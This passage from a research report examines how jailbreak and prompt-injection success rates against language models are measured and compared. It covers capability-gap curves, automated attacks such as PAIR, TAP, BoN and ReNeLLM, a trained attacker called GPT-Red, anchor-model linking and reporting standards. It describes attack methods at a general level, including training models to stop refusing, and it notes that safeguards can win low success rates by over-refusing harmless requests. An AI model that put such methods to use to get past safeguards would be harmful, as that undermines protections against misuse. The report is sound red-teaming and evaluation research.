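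The researchers also tested a version of the model trained to forget hazardous biology. People recovered 51.2% of the answers to 43 questions, and the combined programs recovered 25.6%. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and had struggled with a 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed it and stopped after 240 hours in total, an average of more than five hours per question. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how people and programs compare at similar effort.

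### The gap between attacker and target

In the 2025 contest, people collectively beat every scenario and a program beat 69%, but that program was only one of many possible automated attackers. Replacing the model that writes the attacks can change the result considerably. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this on more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target.

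The researchers trained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing to write attacks. These models then attacked 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers used up to four attack methods, allowed about 25 tries on each of 50 harmful requests, and kept the best method's success rate for each pair of attacker and target. They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. The attackers scored between 15% and 62% on this test.

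More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets generally resisted better. To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t as

gap = ln[a ÷ (1 − a)] − ln[t ÷ (1 − t)]

For each target they then fit a line to the logarithm of the odds of success:

ln[R ÷ (1 − R)] = k × gap + b

R is the success rate, k is how quickly R rises with the gap, and b describes how easily an equally capable attacker breaks the target. Plotted as a percentage, R follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero when the attacker is far less capable than the target, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%.

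Excluding four early Llama models that were unusually hard to break, the researchers' listed curves have a median k of 1.45 and a median b of 1.23. With these values, an attacker succeeds on 77% of goals when it has the same score as its target, and on 16% when it scores 31% and its target scores 77%.

One of the four methods holds a conversation with the target. It did better than some others on well-defended targets, but worse overall than two single-message methods with a similar number of tries. Panfilov and colleagues think it worked better in earlier research because a stronger model, GPT-4, wrote the attacks. So extra messages alone probably don't explain why people did so well in the Scale AI study.

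The published curves can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the variation comes from attackers and how much from targets. The table does this for the predicted log-odds of success, using the 22 open-weight targets.

| | All attackers and targets | Without the four early Llama targets | Also without attackers scoring below 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 28% | 55% | 18% |
| Targets | 70% | 42% | 81% |
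| Pairings | 2% | 3% | 1% |

The attackers' share ranges from 18% to 55% within one experiment, depending on which models we include. Removing the attackers that could barely write a coherent request lowers the share, and removing the four hardest targets raises it. The description "as much as the model" is close to true for the middle column but doesn't hold for the whole experiment.

Pairings of attacker and target account for a small share of the variation partly because smooth curves leave out irregular results. Some of the curves still cross. For an attacker scoring 19%, they predict success on 41% of goals against Mistral 7B and 29% against Qwen2.5 32B, a more capable model. For the strongest attacker, they predict 91% against Mistral and 97% against Qwen. That six-point gap is only about three goals out of 50, so the reversal is less certain than the larger gap for the weaker attacker.

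Two checks supported the general pattern. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets came close to the success rates on newer closed models that were not used in the fit. On a second set of requests, one of the attack methods succeeded more often, but success still rose with the attacker's capability. But the fits are much worse for some of the strongest targets. The curve for OpenAI's o3 explains only 29% of the variation in success rates between attackers, compared with about 80% for several of the Qwen2.5 models.

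The attacker models' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion, as human con artists do. If so, they would be better substitutes for people, but the evidence is weak because models that did well in one subject tended to do well in the others.

### A forecast for human attackers

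If success depends on the gap, an attacker whose capability stays the same will succeed less often as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues apply this to people by assuming that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. They use a typical curve with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. But that value of b doesn't match those of the curves they list for individual targets, so the table also gives forecasts based on the medians of those curves.

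| Target's score | Forecast with k = 1.73, b = −0.79 | Forecast with k = 1.45, b = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 91% |
| 90% | 30% | 77% |
| 95% | 11% | 53% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 9% |

The paper's −0.79 may instead be the gap at which half of the goals succeed, which would give results close to the right-hand column. The success rate falls as the target improves under both readings, but people lose effectiveness much sooner under one than the other.

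Later tests of human experts give the forecast only partial support. In 2025, the time the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours, as the forecast would suggest. But in 2026, experts still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, a far more capable model than any in the capability study. The curve describes about 25 tries per goal, not hours of expert work, so the 2026 result doesn't refute it. The result does mean that human red-teaming can remain useful even when the success rate on a short test falls.

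The four early Llama models support the institute's view that resistance depends mainly on the effort put into defending a model. Llama 2 7B scores only about 21% on MMLU-Pro, so the typical curve predicts that the strongest attacker would succeed on 98% of goals. The curve fitted to that model's own results predicts about 12%. Later Llama models were more capable but much easier to break. Companies may have strengthened their defences as their models became more capable, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of stronger defences from the effect of greater capability.

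The MMLU-Pro score assumed for humans is also doubtful. Nobody measured human red-teamers' scores and compared them with their success, and a person can be good at jailbreaking without knowing much chemistry or law. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry what they learn from one goal to the next, while the automated attacks in their study start afresh each time. People can also use AI to write or run their attacks. These attackers become more capable as their tools improve, so we can't assign them a fixed score.

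### Whether programs agree with each other

If automated attackers rank models differently by safety, they can't all be good substitutes for the same people. The three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues ran on open-weight models differ greatly in method and in how much computation they need. One needs access to the model's internals and makes more than a hundred calculations with the model at each step. Another has a second model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third uses eight stock templates.

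To compare them, the researchers plot a risk-compute curve for each attack and model. For every budget of λ steps, up to ten, they record

R(λ) = share of goals reached within λ steps

C(λ) = average computation spent per goal within λ steps, stopping once the attack succeeds

The curve plots R against C. "Compute to 50% risk" is the value of C at the smallest budget at which at least half of the goals succeed. Suppose each step uses 10 units of compute, 30% of goals succeed on the first step, and another 25% succeed on the second. Every goal needs the first step and 70% need the second, so C(2) is 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17. Since R(2) is 55%, the compute to 50% risk is 17 units.

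The table gives the full results for Qwen3 4B and its retrained version, with computation in trillions of calculations.

| Attack | Success: original | Success: extra training | Compute to 50%: original | Compute to 50%: extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189 |
| Second model rewrites the request | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Stock templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

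The extra training made the model look much stronger under the rewriting attack and much weaker under the attack on its internals. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training covered attacks in ordinary language, while the attack on the internals produces strings that nobody would normally write. They did not test this explanation. Under the rewriting attack, the original version did better when the attack used very little computation, but the retrained version did better beyond that point.

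The two attacks that only send messages are more relevant to a company that keeps its model's internals secret, and the retrained version does better against both. An attacker who has downloaded the model can use all three attacks and could also remove the safety training altogether, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their 22 attacking models.

The same three attacks all ranked the four versions of Tulu 3, each released at a different stage of training, in the same order, although two versions differed by only two points under one attack. All three attacks succeeded on every goal before safety training. Success fell to between 31% and 50% after the first stage of training, then rose at each of the next two stages, reaching 54% to 90%. Large differences in safety training can therefore show up under quite different attacks, and the reversal on Qwen3 does not mean that every comparison will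 have one.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested more attacks on more capable models. They ran 11 automated attacks on five models, using 200 harmful requests and allowing up to 100 model responses per request. Counting responses rather than calculations lets testers include closed models. This count leaves out the attacking model's work, which the researchers counted separately. The table shows five of the attacks.

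| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoN (random changes to the text) | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| CodeAttack (eight fixed templates) | 95.5% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| PAIR (rewriting after each reply) | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 78.5% |
| TAP (branching search) | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
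| ReNeLLM (rewriting within set scenarios) | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% |

BoN's success rate was about 37 percentage points higher on gpt-oss-20b than on GPT-4o, while PAIR's was about 37 points higher on GPT-4o. Both gaps are much too large to be chance with 200 requests. Of all 11 attacks, five succeeded more often on GPT-4o and six on gpt-oss-20b. Results were more consistent for gpt-oss-120b, which was the hardest model to break for nine of the 11 attacks.

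In the full table, attacks account for about 55% of the variance and target models for 23%. Almost all of the remaining 22% comes from particular pairings of attack and model, since sampling error contributes very little. Pairings account for no more than 3% in the capability study's curves, partly because those curves smooth out irregular results and use the best of several methods. But the difference also suggests that a more capable attacking model mostly raises success rates on every target, while a different method can change which target looks weaker.

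ReNeLLM's results also show that the attacking model's capability doesn't determine an attack's success. PAIR, TAP and ReNeLLM all used the same small attacking model, Qwen2.5 7B, but succeeded on 30.5%, 22.5% and 97.0% of goals respectively against gpt-oss-120b. CodeAttack, which uses no attacking model, reached 83.5% with human-written templates. An automated attack can therefore draw on its designers' ingenuity even when its attacking model has little.

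The ranking of the attacks also depended on how many responses were allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led BoN by 60.5% to 43.5% after five responses, but BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests with one response each, a rate that BoN and PAIR had not matched after ten. ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.9 responses per request across the five models, against 42.5 for BoN. However, it made many more calls to its attacking model, and He and colleagues found no attack using such a model that kept both counts low.

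The same automated judge scored all of these responses, and its mistakes may have inflated BoN's rates more than ReNeLLM's because BoN needed many more responses. The protocol also leaves out attacks made over several turns of conversation, which is how the people in the Scale AI study got most of their jailbreaks.

Testers who want a substitute for human attackers could run several different kinds of automated attack and report each result separately, since an average would hide cases where the attacks rank models differently. If one model is weaker than another under every attack, it will probably be weaker against people too.

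### Attackers trained for the job

The programs in these studies used general-purpose models or no model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to attack, though it deals with prompt injection rather than requests for forbidden information. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT‑Red was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks.

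OpenAI had people and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, with scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. In the Scale AI study and the 2025 contest, people had done better than automated attackers.

The 13% is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not report how many people took part, how long they worked or how many attempts they made. The much larger crowd in the original contest, which may have had more time, collectively beat at least 35% of the scenarios on every model. The result is good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but weaker evidence of how far it surpasses the best people.

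The attacker's training mattered as well as its general capability. In ten scenarios that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, which had only been instructed to attack. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might not hold for an attacker with specialised training, because a general test would not measure the new skill.

OpenAI has also used GPT-Red and its predecessors to train its models. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a real improvement, but OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's methods, so attackers with other methods may succeed much more often.

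A low rate against GPT-Red is also weak evidence about other kinds of misuse. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the same GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to stop criminals from using it, so it can serve as a standard attacker inside the company, but outsiders can't use it to compare OpenAI's models with others.

The measured success rate of attacks against GPT-5.1 rose from 13% to 84% without any change to the model. Any published rate can go out of date in this way when better attackers appear, and the typical curve from the capability study gives a rough idea of how fast. If the attacking model's MMLU-Pro score rises from 46% to 62%, its odds of success increase about 2.6 times, which turns a 20% success rate into 39%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight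 model comes out.

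## How rates from different studies could be compared

A company that retests an old model with a stronger attacker gets two success rates for the same model. Comparing models from different companies is harder because the attackers usually differ too. Testers could report how much effort an attack takes instead of how often it succeeds. They could also include one model in both studies as a reference point for comparing the other results, or adjust their results to a common population of attackers.

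### Units of effort

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often an attacker has to try | Work between attempts, and practice beforehand |
| Hours | How long people have to work | Their skill, their tools and other people's earlier discoveries |
| Computation | How much processing an automated attack needs | Human ideas, and time spent designing the attack |
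| Dollars | What an attacker has to pay | Tools the attacker already has, and later changes in price |
| Success relative to an undefended model | How much the safeguards add | How dangerous the undefended model was |

Even a difference in the number of attempts makes success rates hard to compare across studies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have 10 attempts. Depending on how much the cases vary in difficulty, their rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 6.7% to 50%. A reader therefore can't tell whether it is higher or lower than a single-attempt rate of 20% from another study.

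The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives two figures for an automated attacker called Shade: the share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Shade deliberately explores many unpromising approaches, so its success rate per attempt depends partly on how widely it searches. Attempts rarely succeeded in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and several other fields. Shade broke fewer than half of the scenarios in biology and chemistry, but a persistent search could break most of those in cybersecurity and the other fields.

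Counting only responses can leave out a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that ran 250 search steps with 512 candidate prompts in each, or 128,000 candidates in total, and then drew a single final response. Measured by the number of responses, this attack and a method that sent one ready-made prompt would count as equal.

Estimates in dollars can combine computation and labour, as FAR.AI's do, but they don't remove the differences between attackers. At $100 an hour, the seven hours that experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break one system would cost $700. FAR.AI's lower limit for the best-defended models is $14,200, about 20 times as much. This doesn't show that the institute's target was weaker, because FAR.AI's figure is only for a random search.

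Testing attacks on an undefended model shows whether they work. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation. The average success rate across seven kinds of attack was 74.9% without the training and 14.5% with it, about an 18-fold reduction in the odds of success. The 14.5% rate would have been much weaker evidence that the training helped if the attacks had also mostly failed on the undefended model. But outsiders can rarely test a closed model with its safeguards removed.

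MLCommons' Resilience Gap uses the same model's responses to plain requests as a different baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found a negative gap for three of eight open-weight models, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the reworded requests.

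The average gap was 19.81 points in the first version of MLCommons' test and 7.57 in the new one. The two versions tested different models with different attacks, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models have become more resistant. Maple and colleagues also couldn't reproduce some of the success rates published by the attacks' inventors. They blame differing definitions of success, different judges and newer target models.

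### Scoring attackers on several scales at once

Security evaluators have long combined several kinds of effort into one measure. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, they calculate an attack potential from the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) explains that attack potential describes both the attackers a developer assumes and the product's resistance. A certificate therefore specifies how capable an attacker the product should withstand.

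GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, compares the points on the general scale with those on a version for smartcards. The table shows three of the factors.

| Factor | General scale | Smartcards: finding the attack | Smartcards: using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) to 10 (over four months) |
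| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) requires evaluators to give one score for finding an attack and another for using it, and then add the two. Separate scores would suit jailbreaks, because an expert may need days to find one that a novice can then copy in a minute. A study that reported both scores would show how much protection remained after somebody published the method.

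The time scale would need finer steps. The UK AI Security Institute broke one system in ten minutes and another in seven hours, but both times fall in the lowest band of the general scale, so both systems would get the same score for time. The second system would still score higher on expertise, because a layman could have copied the public attack that broke the first.

Adding the points can also give very different attackers similar totals. A layman who needs more than six months and only public information scores 19 on the three factors in the table. A team of experts that needs less than a week and critical inside information scores 20. A company worried about lone novices would want to know which of these attacks its model had withstood, so testers should publish the separate scores along with the total.

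Smartcards also differ from AI services in ways that affect the score. GlobalPlatform points out that manufacturers often can't update smartcards but regularly patch connected devices, which are mostly attacked remotely. AI services are more like connected devices. An attack that took months to find may be useless once the company blocks it, but until then anyone with an account may be able to use it.

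### Linking studies through an anchor model

An anchor model is one that two studies both test, so that researchers can put their other results on one scale. The simplest method uses the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. For jailbreaks it becomes

ln[s ÷ (1 − s)] = a − r − d

where s is the chance of success, a is the attacker's ability, r is the model's resistance and d is the difficulty of the goal. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when the chance is 50%, positive above that and negative below it.

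Suppose that two studies used different attackers and different goals, but both tested model Z.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | not tested |
| Model Y | not tested | 20% |
| Anchor model Z | 80% | 20% |

In study 1, the log-odds of success are 0.41 on X and 1.39 on Z. The attackers and goals were the same for both models, so a and d cancel out when we subtract:

r(X) − r(Z) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

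In study 2, the rates on Y and Z are equal, so r(Y) − r(Z) = 0. X is therefore more resistant than Y by 0.98, even though the raw success rate on X is three times that on Y. Study 1 had much stronger attackers or easier goals, as shown by its success rate on Z, which was four times study 2's. The model predicts that study 2's attackers, working on their own goals, would succeed 8.6% of the time on X.

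*Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017), which applies the Rasch model to internet connections, calls this separation of ability from difficulty "invariant comparison". Applied to jailbreaks, it means that a comparison between two models should give the same result whichever attackers are used.

An anchor adds uncertainty because the comparison depends on four measured rates instead of two. If each rate comes from 100 independent goals, the standard error of the difference between X and Y is

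√[1 ÷ (100 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 3 ÷ (100 × 0.8 × 0.2)] = 0.48

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 1.92, so these studies would only just show that X is more resistant. With 400 goals per rate, it would run from 0.51 to 1.45. Neither interval includes the uncertainty from which attackers happened to take part, which is larger when there are only a few.

Averaging over goals of unequal difficulty introduces another error, because it shrinks the measured gap between models. Suppose that attackers succeed on Z 88% of the time with easy goals and 12% with hard ones, for an average of 50%. On a model that is more resistant by 1 in log-odds, they succeed 73% and 5% of the time, for an average of 39%. The log-odds of the two averages differ by only 0.45, less than half of the true gap. The shrinkage depends on how much the goals vary in difficulty, so it can differ between studies. Researchers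 can avoid it by fitting the Rasch model to the results for each goal, but only if those results are published.

An anchor model's jailbreak rate also has to fall between 0% and 100%, because neither extreme has finite log-odds. Nguyen and colleagues got rates of 0% or 100% in five of 24 cases with the judge that checked for specific and convincing answers. FAR.AI's leaderboard recorded no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, so that count could not have been used to link the leaderboard to another study. A study of leading models may therefore need one well-defended anchor and one weaker one.

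The anchor must stay the same between studies too. Companies change the safeguards on their own services, sometimes in response to the test itself, whereas anyone can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model. However, attackers can practise on an open-weight model for as long as they like. Testers should also avoid anchors that helped to produce the attacks. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for their attacks by trying them on three models, and later realised that one of these was also among the eight they were testing. They warn that this model's Resilience Gap may be too large. Using it as an anchor would make other models look more resistant than they are.

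A model's general ability can't substitute for a missing anchor. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on GPQA, a science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public contest.

### When the anchor misleads

The Rasch model leaves out any attacker-by-model interaction. If i(a, m) is the extra success that attackers a have on model m in particular, the linked estimate of r(X) − r(Y) is off by

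[i(1, Z) − i(1, X)] − [i(2, Z) − i(2, Y)]

where 1 and 2 are the attackers in each study. Suppose that study 1's attackers knew a published jailbreak for Z, which raised their success rate on it from 47% to 80%. Without that jailbreak, X would have looked less resistant than Z by about 0.5, and so less resistant than Y. One piece of knowledge about the anchor would have reversed the ranking of two other models.

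Real attacks can differ by this much. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which programs attacked defended coding assistants. They also tried two families of attack on three general models. One starts with ordinary programming requests to get malicious code, and the other starts with innocent security questions to get harmful explanations.

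| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming requests | 57.5% | 31.5% | 77.5% |
| Security questions | 85.0% | 53.0% | 44.5% |

We can treat each row as a separate study and use Claude as the anchor. On programming requests, the log-odds of a successful jailbreak were 2.0 higher for Nova Pro than for Claude. Claude's jailbreak rate on security questions was 53%, so the Rasch model predicts 89% for Nova Pro, but the actual rate was 44.5%. The same calculation for Llama predicts 77%, fairly close to the actual 85%.

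A second anchor is a sensible check because the gap between two anchors should be the same in both studies. With Llama and Claude as anchors, however, the gap would have been 1.1 in one study and 1.6 in the other, which might have seemed close enough for this problem to go unnoticed. Even when two anchors behave alike, that is weak evidence that a third model will behave the same way.

Horal and colleagues used different judges for code and for explanations, and the two families had different goals, so some of the reversal may come from the goals or the judging. Separate studies often differ in these ways too.

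The results of Nguyen and colleagues, who used the same goals and judge throughout, allow a broader test. Six of their methods had success rates above 0% and below 100% on both Vicuna and Qwen3. If the Rasch model held, Qwen3 would be more resistant than Vicuna by roughly the same amount under all six. The estimates of this difference range from −0.75 to 3.75, which is too wide to be due to chance. The largest is for an attack in which the target model rewrites the requests, so changing the target also changed the attacker. By contrast, the gap between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost the same for FAR.AI's random search and its expert. Linking seems to work when attackers combine similar techniques, but it can fail badly when their techniques differ.

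A tournament in which every attacker faced every defender would show how large the interactions between them were. The results would be harder to interpret if attackers adapted to each defender, as Horal and colleagues' system does by probing a model and then favouring the attacks that work best on it. With only the two attack families in the table, such an attacker would reach 85% on Llama, 53% on Claude and 77.5% on Nova Pro. These figures are a good measure of the threat from an adaptive attacker, but they don't show Nova Pro's relative strength against security questions. Organisers would therefore need to publish results for each method as well as each team.

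### Ratings in other kinds of test

Statistical models of this kind are common in AI testing, although the clearest published examples come from outside jailbreaking. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on security tasks, fits a Rasch model to the results of 11 agents on 250 tasks. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for the top, middle and bottom groups. Every agent attempted every task four times, so the model ranked the agents in the same order as their raw scores. The model is more useful for ranking when the tasks differ between participants, as they do for attackers in separate jailbreak studies.

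Chess players use a similar system, Elo ratings. The underlying Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength θ, and the log-odds that player i beats player j are θ(i) − θ(j). A jailbreak attempt fits this form if the attacker and the model are the two players. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates language models by the quality of their answers, converts strengths to the Elo scale with

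Elo = 1500 + (400 ÷ ln 10) × θ

On that scale, X's advantage over Y in the worked example is 170 points. Only differences between ratings have meaning. A resistance rating of 1700 does not by itself mean that a model is safe, and a company could not use it alone to predict how often real attackers will succeed.

Ratings also drift if the scale depends on who is taking part. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI agents in games, fixes the scale to the average rating of a set of unchanged models, so newcomers can't shift it. It also gives each game equal weight, however often the agents play it. A jailbreak leaderboard could likewise weight goals equally, since contestants tend to concentrate their attempts on a few.

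Panfilov and colleagues' curves for automated attackers also use log-odds, but they let the effect of the attacker's capability vary by target. This captures one kind of interaction between attacker and target, in which a model resists weak attackers well and strong ones poorly, but not the kind in which an attacker knows one model's particular weakness.

MLCommons already uses an anchor, but with ratios instead of log-odds. Maple and colleagues divide each model's rate of unsafe responses by that of a fixed reference model. A model with up to half the reference rate is "Very Good", and one with at least three times the reference rate is "Poor". Unlike log-odds, ratios have a ceiling. If the reference model gave unsafe responses 40% of the time under attack, no model's ratio could exceed 2.5, so even a model that always gave unsafe responses would avoid a "Poor" grade.

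### From testers to real attackers

Linking studies can show which model is more resistant, but a company also wants to know how often real attackers will succeed. Testers can estimate this by recording results separately for each type of attacker, then weighting each type's success rate by its expected share of real attackers. The types should reflect whatever affects success most, including skill, time, tools and knowledge of the safeguards.

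Reweighting costs precision when the testers differ greatly from the real attackers. Suppose that a company hires 40 experts and 10 novices, but expects 90% of real attackers to be novices. Each novice's result then gets 36 times the weight of each expert's. With weights w, the equivalent number of equally weighted testers is

(Σw)² ÷ Σw²

which is about 12, so the company paid 50 people for the precision of 12. No weighting can help if a type is missing altogether. A test without state-backed hackers gives no direct evidence of how often they would succeed.

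The share of real attackers at each skill level is the hardest part to know. Companies can study the accounts they ban, but those exclude the people who got through unnoticed, who are probably more skilled. Reporting a range may therefore be more honest than reporting one figure. If 5% of novices and 60% of experts jailbreak a model, and experts make up between 1% and 10% of real attackers, the expected rate is between 5.6% and 10.5%. Another model with an expected rate between 14% and 18% would be weaker over the whole range, so a company could compare the two without knowing the exact share of experts.

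### From effort to delay

Clymer and colleagues convert red teamers' effort into the delay that safeguards would cause for a real attacker. Their example concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks on a harmful project. An attacker with an unprotected model makes Q useful requests a day, so r requests take r ÷ Q days. The red team measures E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. The central assumption is

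p_post(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r ÷ Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success with an unprotected and a protected model. In other words, the attacker makes the same progress from the same answers but gets them later.

For example, suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker can use two a day. The project takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If the red team needed 45 days to get all 60 answers, the project takes 75 days with the safeguards. Suppose also that it would take 100 days without AI, and that anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of causing the harm.

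| | Project length | Attackers who persist that long | Risk per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 30 days | 20% | 2% |
| Protected model | 75 days | 4% | 0.4% |
| No AI | 100 days | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Clymer and colleagues compare the risk from each model with the risk when attackers have no AI, because some would succeed anyway. The unprotected model adds 1.75 percentage points to the risk and the protected model adds 0.15, so the safeguards remove about 91% of the added risk.

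The result depends on how the red team's time adds up across requests. If one day's work produced a universal jailbreak for all 60 requests, the project would take only 31 days and the safeguards would prevent almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues assume that the company looks for such jailbreaks and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. They count this process as part of the defence, so the test has to include it.

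Banning red teamers would interrupt their work and make the results more erratic, so in the main test the company only tells them when it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the company adds that time for each ban the red teamers would have received.

To keep the red team stronger than the novices, the company hires contractors with proven skill, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors may not own shares in the company. They can work on the requests in any order, while a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order. These choices should make the estimated delay shorter than the one novices would face.

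That caution is useful for deciding whether one model is safe enough to release, but it makes models from different companies hard to compare. Suppose two models would each delay a novice by 100 days. If one company's testers work five times as fast as novices and the other's work twice as fast, the companies will report delays of 20 and 50 days. Both are valid lower limits, yet the second model looks much safer. Having both teams attack the same anchor model would show how much faster one team works.

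Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and attackers' persistence, none of which jailbreak tests measure. But when two AI models face the same attackers and would do the same damage, the number of attempts and the damage affect both equally, so the comparison depends mainly on the delays and on how many attackers would persist through them.

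### GovAI's proposals

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations to AI companies. GovAI wants companies to report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also wants them to report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.

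Shared benchmarks would remove differences in goals between studies, since those differences alone can change a ranking. Reporting how often a model blocks harmless requests would expose companies that get a low success rate by refusing too much. The model's performance after a jailbreak also matters, because a jailbreak can make answers worse, and a bad answer may not help an attacker much.

A standard reporting form would show readers how two companies' red teams differed. But if the teams differed greatly in skill, readers would still not know which company's model was more resistant. To compare the models, the companies would need a common red team or a common anchor model.

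GovAI also recommends separate results for each major way a company offers its model, since safeguards can differ between platforms and levels of access. Published comparisons often give one rate for a model that customers can use under several sets of safeguards, and separate results would fix this. GovAI further recommends that companies strengthen safeguards as models become more capable, reassess them after new findings, and give vetted scientists wider access with extra oversight.

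GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several results into a judgement about whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a particular kind of attacker. Like attack potential, these levels tie the result to a type of attacker, and they would have the same weakness if a good score on one measure could hide a bad score on another. GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly cover the model's own safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release, so there is little evidence yet for setting the levels.

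### What a study should report

There is already a reporting standard for a neighbouring kind of test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM*, consulted 23 experts on what companies should disclose when they test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that jailbreak studies define success explicitly, give each method the same number of responses, check their judges and report how failures accumulate over repeated tries. For other researchers to link or reweight the results, a study should report:

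- the model's exact version, the date, the type of access and the safeguards in place;
- the goals, or how the testers chose them, and how often plain requests succeeded;
- how the testers recruited or built the attackers, with their pay, instructions, tools and knowledge of the defence;
- each attacker's skill, measured before the test;
- the attempts, hours and computation spent on each goal, including practice and attacks that failed;
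- the rule for success, and the judge's error rates on each model;
- results for at least two unchanged anchor models, attacked under the same conditions;
- the number of successes and tries for each combination of attacker, model and goal, with anonymous labels for people and sensitive goals.
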